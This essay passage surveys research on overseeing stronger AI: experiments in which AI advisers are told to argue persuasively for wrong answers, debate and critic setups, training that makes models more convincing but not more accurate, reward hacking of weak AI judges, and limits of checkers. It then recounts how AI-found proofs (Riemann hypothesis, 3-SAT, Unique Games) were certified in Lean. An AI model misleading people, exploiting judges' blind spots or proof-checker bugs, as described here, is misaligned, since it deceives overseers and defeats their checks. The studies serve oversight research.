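In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students got about 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first two experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, right or wrong.

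For the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, a question the student felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the student. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second didn't.

In a third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser had the harder task of talking students out of a right answer in which their average confidence was 95%. The table shows how many students ended up choosing the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

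| Student's first answer to the fifth question | Adviser's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that, on average, about 40% of unsure students would have switched anyway, far below the 89%.

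Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them easier to fool when an adviser was right four times and then argued for a falsehood. Among students who felt sure of a right answer, that adviser talked 67% out of it if they had seen its good record and 38% if they hadn't. An AI that gave good advice until the stakes were high would benefit from its record in the same way. So Karnofsky's feedback loops help people reject bad advisers, but people can't use them to tell which good advisers will stay good.

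The students had some ability to recognise the truth. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about the questions in those conversations. When they were unsure, the adviser was no more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. This is a problem for checking superhuman plans, because people would often be unsure about them.

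Much of the advisers' influence came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, advisers that could argue changed 42% of students' answers, while a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer changed 17%. In a fourth experiment, students adopted AI advisers' answers 83% of the time and human advisers' answers 65% of the time. Students were also bad at working out why an adviser was wrong, and in the first experiment they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

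OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, and nobody had trained it on what fools these students. A stronger model with that training would presumably have done better, and it wouldn't need good arguments to do so. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an AI answer's length, formality and number of citations, which an AI can supply for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

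### Giving people a second adviser

If one AI persuades people of a wrong answer, a second AI might be able to correct them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was exploratory research or a restriction on an existing market. The experimenters deliberately gave about half the judges a mistaken belief about the subject at the start.

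Judges who read a debate between two copies of the model improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

In the comparison with a single adviser, the experimenters assigned that adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. This is a fair test of an adviser that is as likely to argue for a falsehood as for the truth, but judges would have scored better with one that was usually honest. The percentages imply only about 92 judges for the debates and 80 for the single adviser, so the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence, although those judges started below 50% and so had more room to improve.

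Even after a debate, judges were wrong 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones. The accuracy of these combined votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk to each other after reading the debate did not help. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A checker could therefore act only on the verdicts she felt sure of, but she would leave most questions undecided.

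Debaters can also win votes by how they argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to influence how judges read the rest. These tricks moved verdicts about 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent.

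Two features of the experiment probably made the tricks look more powerful than they would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent was replying to the original version and never pointed out the fallacy or the padding. Debate is supposed to work because the opponent can point out such flaws. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to unchallenged rhetoric, but it did not test how much a good challenge would help.

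### When a critic helps an AI judge

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers also use AI judges, often weaker models that they trust more. Debate helped these judges less in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. For most of the other models they tested, accuracy changed little or fell.

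To find out what makes the difference, Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it could agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

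The critic helped in three of the five pairings, raising the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single criticism produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. All five pairings had the gap on which Christiano's argument relies, but the gap didn't predict where a critic would help. The models solved 60–74% of problems and correctly judged 76–91% of proposed solutions. This is a real advantage, because a model that accepted every solution it produced would be right only about as often as it solved the problem.

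The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones did predict success. In the two unsuccessful pairings the critic had no such advantage, and the judges also largely stopped checking for themselves. Without a critic, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarised what each side had said. Because both problems appeared together, and in only two pairings, the study cannot show which mattered more.

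A person might react to a critic the way gpt-oss-20B did. If she hears that an expert AI has already reviewed a plan, she has less reason to work through it herself, so the critic may end up replacing her check instead of improving it.

### Advisers trained to win approval

In the studies so far, experimenters told a model what to argue or asked it for its honest view. But when developers train a model on human approval, they reward it for whatever convinces the graders.

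Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models with human feedback and then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether the models' answers were right. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The result is a small-scale example of what Yudkowsky predicted, that an AI trained on human ratings will learn the raters' mistakes.

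Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried training models to write solutions that are easy to check, using school mathematics problems. A "helpful" model wrote correct solutions, a "sneaky" model wrote wrong solutions designed to pass, and a much smaller model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's, which had become more convincing. The method also needs known right answers during training to determine which model is being helpful.

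Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics using only the verdicts of a fixed, weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver's approval from the judge kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit mistakes that the judge made consistently. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it was trained on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

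Slower training may explain part of the delay. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues made each learning step a quarter of the usual size. Only about half of the training went into solving problems, so the solver had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses. But this doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic could cheat too. In early runs it learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which they admit can leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In mathematics, experimenters can detect such cheating by comparing verdicts with the answer key, but developers who train an AI on plans without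 an answer key would see only that the critic often won.

### What happens as the adviser gets stronger

In all these studies the adviser is only somewhat better than the judge, and often both are worse than a human expert. Whether the results apply to superhuman AI depends on how they change as the gap between adviser and judge grows.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems from 12 test sets in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Most checkers accepted most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, but wrong solutions were harder to catch when they came from stronger models. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

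Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that this is because a weak model's mistakes tend to contradict something else in its solution, while a strong model that overlooks a case early on reasons consistently from there and produces a solution that is consistent but wrong. Kempe's proof about map colouring was wrong in the same way.

A check that catches so few errors is almost useless. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its right solutions and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. About 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are right, compared with 50% before the check. If a strong model is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of its right solutions but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted solutions are right, compared with 80% before the check. People are still better off with the strong model, but nearly all of their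 confidence comes from its general record rather than the check.

A better checker is the obvious remedy, and models that were better at solving problems did tend to be better at checking solutions. The relationship was close on problems of medium difficulty. It largely disappeared on hard ones, and in mathematics even the best checkers levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters for checking strong models' solutions. Today's models are far better at both solving and checking, so these figures are out of date. But a person judging a superhuman plan would be in the position of the weak checker, and people's ability to check doesn't improve with each new model.

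These were also honest mistakes, which should be easier to find than an adversarial proposer's.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures the gap in ability between overseers and the AI models they oversee using Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. A chess player rated 400 points lower than an opponent can expect a total score of about 1 from every 11 games. The models played four different games in which one side oversees the other. The paper then estimates how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which is then trusted to check a still stronger one.

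| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about finding sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In three of the games, oversight does little better than the weaker chess player's 9%. Debate does much better, although it still fails about half the time. Its advantage supports the idea that the rules of an exchange can partly make up for a judge's weakness. All four success rates fall when the supervised AI is stronger.

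The estimates extend a curve fitted to games between existing models. Nobody has measured how far that curve holds for an AI that is better than every person, or how many points would separate such an AI from the people checking its plans.

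## The Riemann hypothesis proof, certified before anyone understood it

The judges in these experiments had little except arguments to rely on. In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof, found with an AI, that none of them had read. They accepted it within a day because computers could check it.

The proof concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers and takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) as inputs. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that this function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2. This limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a known estimate. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is 78,628, the true count is 78,498, and the hypothesis allows a difference of at most about 550.

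### From release to certification

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. He published the proof only as Lean code, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. The code ends in five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four that extend it to the functions that govern primes in regular sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. A week earlier, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

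A prose version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge said he would bet that most of it is unnecessary. His note had put the length at more than 250,000 pages, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom said surprised him more than the claim itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted three days later that this figure was a joke.

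Mathematicians usually need months to check a claim this important, as Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but this one took a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that both the statement and the proof were correct. Human experts review Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics.

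On 25 November Luke Sernau posted two much shorter versions of the proof, made with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they prove the same five theorems. According to the accompanying description, no mathematician had read the proof through. The table shows how long that would take at five seconds a line, eight hours a day.

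| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | about 2,950 days |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 52 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 13 days |

Five seconds is far too little time for a line that relies on theory the reader hasn't learned. The readable edition is also four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version isn't the easiest to follow.

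### Did the code prove the right theorem?

The certification followed four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on the blog Xena eight days before the proof appeared. He asked whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

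Computers can do most of the work on the middle two. Compiling the code makes Lean process every file, which takes a powerful machine when there are millions of lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got identical results.

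Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. For example, someone could define an easier function, call it the zeta function and prove the hypothesis about that. To rule this out, volunteers put Mathlib's exact statement of the hypothesis into a separate file. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement.

That left people to judge whether Mathlib's statement is right. It states that for every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, if the zeta function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could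 have tailored it to suit the proof.

Buzzard's example of a misstated theorem is a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false unless it excludes 0. This slip would be harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip is dangerous when it makes a statement too easy to prove, as when 1 × 8,051 counted as a factorisation.

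Mathematicians have some protection against that. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in regular sequences, which would have been difficult with badly wrong definitions. And when combined with earlier formal work, Alpöge's proof yields Robin's inequality, a statement about ordinary whole numbers that is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040,

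sum of the divisors of n < 1.781… × n × ln(ln n)

The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,877. Those of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just over its limit of about 19,237. A person who has never heard of complex numbers can understand this statement, so mistakes in it are much easier to spot.

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually easy case. According to Buzzard, formally stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. For a recent AI-made proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and he found that for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader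 who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

A real-world plan would be even harder to specify, because no trusted library defines "a good outcome for the world".

### Hidden assumptions and faulty checkers

Lean lets users add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, and mark unfinished steps with the placeholder "sorry". Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. Rubinstein therefore scanned all the source files for such shortcuts and had Lean list every axiom the five theorems depend on. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these lets users pick a member of any non-empty collection without saying which. Mathematicians have to decide for themselves whether to accept such axioms, and nearly all do.

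They also had to decide whether to trust the checking programs. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check every proof. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in the kernel and in other checkers that summer. Some worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless somebody told it to.

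The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers, and Breitner counts 36 in a public collection. But if Lean's logic itself had a flaw, all of them might reproduce it. Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming the consistency of ordinary set theory, which most of mathematics also relies on.

The certifiers ran con-leche and several other checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. According to Maier, some of the longest runs were unfinished on 22 November. The compact edition was far easier to process, and by 26 November it had passed a full comparison and checks by six kernels in a run of about five hours.

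The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written before the certification, objected that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. That is true of any long proof, and the evidence for this one is better than for most. Even Kempe's short proof about map colouring was accepted for eleven years before anyone found the error.

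Mathematicians couldn't read Alpöge's correct proof, but they could read a rival proof that turned out to be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and was not ready to publish. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

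### What people understood by early December

Alpöge could describe the strategy. His proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, you construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution but not everywhere. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 roots, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If every solution is a tenfold root, just as 2 is a threefold root of (x − 2)³, then each one counts as ten of the 100 roots, so the equation has at most ten solutions.

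You can detect a polynomial's repeated roots by differentiating it. Prime numbers are harder to handle because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetitions with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to X, the chain's length grows like the square root of X, so primes up to a million need roughly a thousand lifts.

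Alpöge said that he guided the search to a promising simple case and that Claude then went well beyond him. He admitted that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Guides to the proof appeared quickly. Rubinstein had a 164-page draft the day after the announcement and a 265-page draft the next day, which he wrote with three AI systems. The longer draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in the classical language of number theory, none of which it proves outright. Someone who mastered it would know how the parts of the proof fit together, but not why some of the most important parts are true.

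McBurnett lists several other efforts. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account with Claude that marks the steps taken on trust, and Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map linking the argument to the code. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

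### The dispute over proofs nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight. They say mathematicians have always valued proofs partly because a person can, in principle, check one alone without having to trust anyone else. Human proofs have gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation for why they work anyway is that someone could fill in every gap and produce a formal proof. On that view, a readable proof is a convenient sketch of the ideal, formal one. De Toffoli and Duede think that large numbers of unreadable formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider this ideal.

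Their point about checking alone is weaker than it looks, because anyone with a big enough computer can check Alpöge's proof without trusting him, Anthropic or Claude. Few people could check the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups for themselves, since it fills well over 10,000 journal pages. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a person who runs the checker doesn't learn why the theorem holds, because she only finds out whether the proof passes. Whether to call the code a "proof" is mostly a question of terminology.

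For some purposes, it is enough to know that the proof is correct. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test that always distinguishes primes from other numbers, provided the generalised hypothesis holds. Mathematicians can drop this condition without understanding theta lifts, although a different fast test, known since 2002, doesn't need it.

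Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that what matters to him is mathematics' consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. He has personal reasons to care. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. He then led a project to produce a formal proof, which took more than a decade.

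Terence Tao takes a position between these two. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he places Alpöge's result at the far end of a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls proof digestion. This includes explaining a proof, refereeing it, and eventually finding the "right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). He considers finding the right proof the most valuable part.

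An old example shows what he means. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

Tao wants people to be rewarded for this work because he doesn't assume it will happen by itself. He calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", since AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch are more hopeful, and imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made proofs into a form people can follow. Etingof has disclosed that he consults part-time for Anthropic.

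Others also expect understanding to come, but disagree about when. Alpöge thought somebody would massively simplify the proof, and probably at once. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. It could take even longer. By 1997, mathematicians had greatly reduced the number of cases in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, but 633 remained and the proof still needed a computer.

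### Shorter, but still unread

The proof's later shortening supports Alpöge's optimism up to a point. Five days after the release, the compact edition was more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the original's 17 million lines were a poor measure of how hard the ideas are. Anyone who saw them on 20 November and concluded that no human could ever follow the argument would have been judging mostly by lines the proof didn't need.

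But Sernau's team used Claude to shorten the proof without any mathematician reading it through. A program can delete repeated lemmas and merge similar steps without making the main idea any clearer. De Toffoli and Duede could accept all these improvements and still say that nobody had gained any insight. The guides are better evidence that people are learning, though Rubinstein's still had its thirteen unproved statements.

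People who understand the method should also be able to put it to new uses. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the proof to an analogous hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the result depends on three published theorems that nobody had yet formalised as part of it. McBurnett notes that AI was doing much of the work on this and the other follow-ups. So Axiom's extension is good evidence that the method applies more widely, but weak evidence that any person has learned to use it.

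## AI results that experts checked or reworked within weeks

In early December, nobody could yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Experts needed only days to understand much more of an algorithm that AI systems had found a few weeks earlier.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis, which had stood since 1999, was a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm for 3-SAT, the guest-list problem, could be. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), a catalogue entry last verified that August, listed no known way to reach a final answer.

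On 16 October an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that beats the limit. According to Anthropic, the model had no human input and wrote 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI announced a similar algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own within a day or so. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Anthropic posted its paper on Hexagon, a new preprint server where contributors state how much of a paper they understand, and answered "some parts".

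People can usually test an algorithm by running it, but this one beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to hold, so they had to rely on the proof. Szeider compared the Lean statement with the theorem OpenAI had announced and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses a slightly weaker version, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

OpenAI arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to study the proof with Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist. Lance Fortnow didn't wait for them, writing on the blog Computational Complexity two days after the announcement that he hadn't verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

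By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Any algorithm that beats the limit refutes the hypothesis, so they could simplify a lot by not aiming for the best running time. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the result. In it, O'Donnell also mentions a new consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux had already noticed, about how quickly an ordinary algorithm can imitate a machine that guesses its answers and then checks them.

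Specialists could re-explain the result in two days, after 27 years of failed attempts at the problem. But Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, whose 18-page proof appeared a month later, used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, according to a statement that Cook quotes. They credit themselves with the main ideas.

### How the algorithm beats exhaustive search

A version small enough to check by hand shows the central idea. Suppose four clerks divide the host's 400 demands among themselves. Each clerk makes a table of every way to invite or leave out the guests her demands mention, and marks each combination 1 if it meets all her demands and 0 if it doesn't. A guest list works if its entry is 1 in all four tables. To count the lists that work, you multiply the four entries for each possible list and add up the products, which so far is still exhaustive search.

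Suppose that Ann appears in the demands of clerks 1 and 3, and Bob in those of clerks 2 and 4. Each clerk keeps her own copy of the decision, with 1 for "invite" and 0 for "leave out". The copies are a₁ and a₃ for Ann, and b₂ and b₄ for Bob. The count must ignore any combination in which two copies of a decision differ, so it needs a factor that equals 1 when both pairs agree and 0 otherwise.

Let s(x, y) be −1 if x and y are both 1, and +1 otherwise. If an odd number of the four copies are 1, set the factor to 0. If not, set it to

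½ × [s(a₁, b₂) × s(a₃, b₄) + s(a₁, b₄) × s(a₃, b₂)]

If both pairs agree, both products are 1, so the factor is 1. If both pairs disagree, one product is 1 and the other is −1, so they cancel and the factor is 0. If only one pair disagrees, the number of 1s is odd, so the factor is also 0.

The formula is useful because clerks can merge their tables differently for each product. For the first product, clerk 1 merges with clerk 2, and clerk 3 with clerk 4. The two merged offices then only compare whether each has an odd or even number of invitations, which leaves two possibilities instead of the four they would have if they compared their decisions about Ann and Bob separately. For the second product, clerk 1 merges with clerk 4, and clerk 2 with clerk 3.

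With one shared guest per pair of clerks, replacing four possibilities with two products of two possibilities each saves no work. But a nineteenth-century formula called the eight-square identity makes the same kind of replacement for three shared guests per pair. It reduces the 64 combinations of six decisions to two sums of eight possibilities each, or 16 in all.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, which Ruhollah Majdoddin posted four days after OpenAI's announcement, explains how to build on this. With many shared guests, one way of merging works better for some terms and the other works better for others, so most of the saving disappears at the first level. Anthropic's algorithm repeats the trick on larger and larger groups. Each level squares the number of clerks and divides the exponent in the running time by the square root of 2, about 1.4.

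This is also why the algorithm is useless in practice. Two levels halve the exponent and turn 4 clerks into 256. Cutting the exponent by a factor of 1,000 takes about 20 levels, which require more than 2^2,000,000 clerks.

Majdoddin explained the construction and also changed it. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he reduced the size at which the construction beats the best existing methods from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. He also proved limits on what any method of the same general type can achieve. Within a week, experts could explain the method, adapt it and say where it fails. But Claude models searched for and developed the proofs in Majdoddin's paper under his direction, so it's hard to say how much of that understanding is his.

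### Repairing what depended on the hypothesis

Hundreds of published results had assumed the hypothesis, and a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues found that most of the results were easy to repair. Researchers usually show that a puzzle is hard by translating 3-SAT into it. One well-known translation turns a formula of size s into a puzzle of size about s², drawn so that no lines cross. The old hypothesis therefore ruled out solving a puzzle of size n in time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than √n. With the same translation, the 1990 conjecture, which has not been refuted, still rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below one half, such as 0.49.

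The computer scientist Pasin Manurangsi proposed an equivalent replacement the day after OpenAI's announcement. In November, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) derived the refutation again as part of a wider theory of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. It didn't recover OpenAI's full running time, but it set the result beside two others about finding groups of connected points in networks. The paper is a further sign that people had learned something they could use elsewhere.

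### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which can be explained with a seating problem. A host has to seat guests at numbered tables and gets demands such as "Bob sits one table after Ann". Once Ann has a table, only one table will do for Bob. If some seating meets every demand, it's easy to find, because you can try each table for the first guest and follow the demands from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when even the best seating breaks a few demands. Given enough tables, it should be NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish lists of demands where some seating meets 99% of them from lists where no seating meets more than 1%.

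For a large family of optimisation problems, a standard technique finds answers provably within some percentage of the best one. Researchers cared about Khot's conjecture because, if it is true, doing even slightly better is NP-hard.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026 with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes how it reached his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that night, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Much of it was unclear or made no sense to her, and it repeatedly referred to earlier work without explaining how that work applied. But she judged that the proof contains a completely new construction.

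Moshkovitz could tell from a first reading, before she could follow the argument, that something in the proof was new. This fits Christiano's view that a researcher can recognise an important idea she couldn't have had herself. But Moshkovitz also knew that a computer had accepted the proof. A referee who received such a paper without that check might well have stopped reading after a few pages, and someone reading a plan that nobody could formalise would have little reason to keep going.

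Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theories describe the forces between subatomic particles, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists can calculate predictions by replacing space and time with a fine grid, but nobody had proved that the results converge to a consistent theory as the grid gets finer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that such a theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

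On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, that the theory exists. The second half, the mass gap, remained open. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. They therefore took at most five weeks to check an answer to a question that had been on the Clay list for 26 years.

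People had more to decide here than in the other cases. Jaffe and Witten write in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem, that mathematicians lacked even a precise definition of a quantum theory of this kind in four dimensions. Mathematicians have lists of axioms that a quantum field theory ought to satisfy, and a proof checker can confirm that a construction satisfies them. But it takes someone who knows what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory to judge whether the construction deserves the name.

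Existing Lean code covered only a little of this ground. In March, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) had formalised a four-dimensional theory of non-interacting particles and proved in Lean that it satisfies one standard list of axioms. The paper presented this as a proof of concept. Yang–Mills theory is much harder because its particles do interact.

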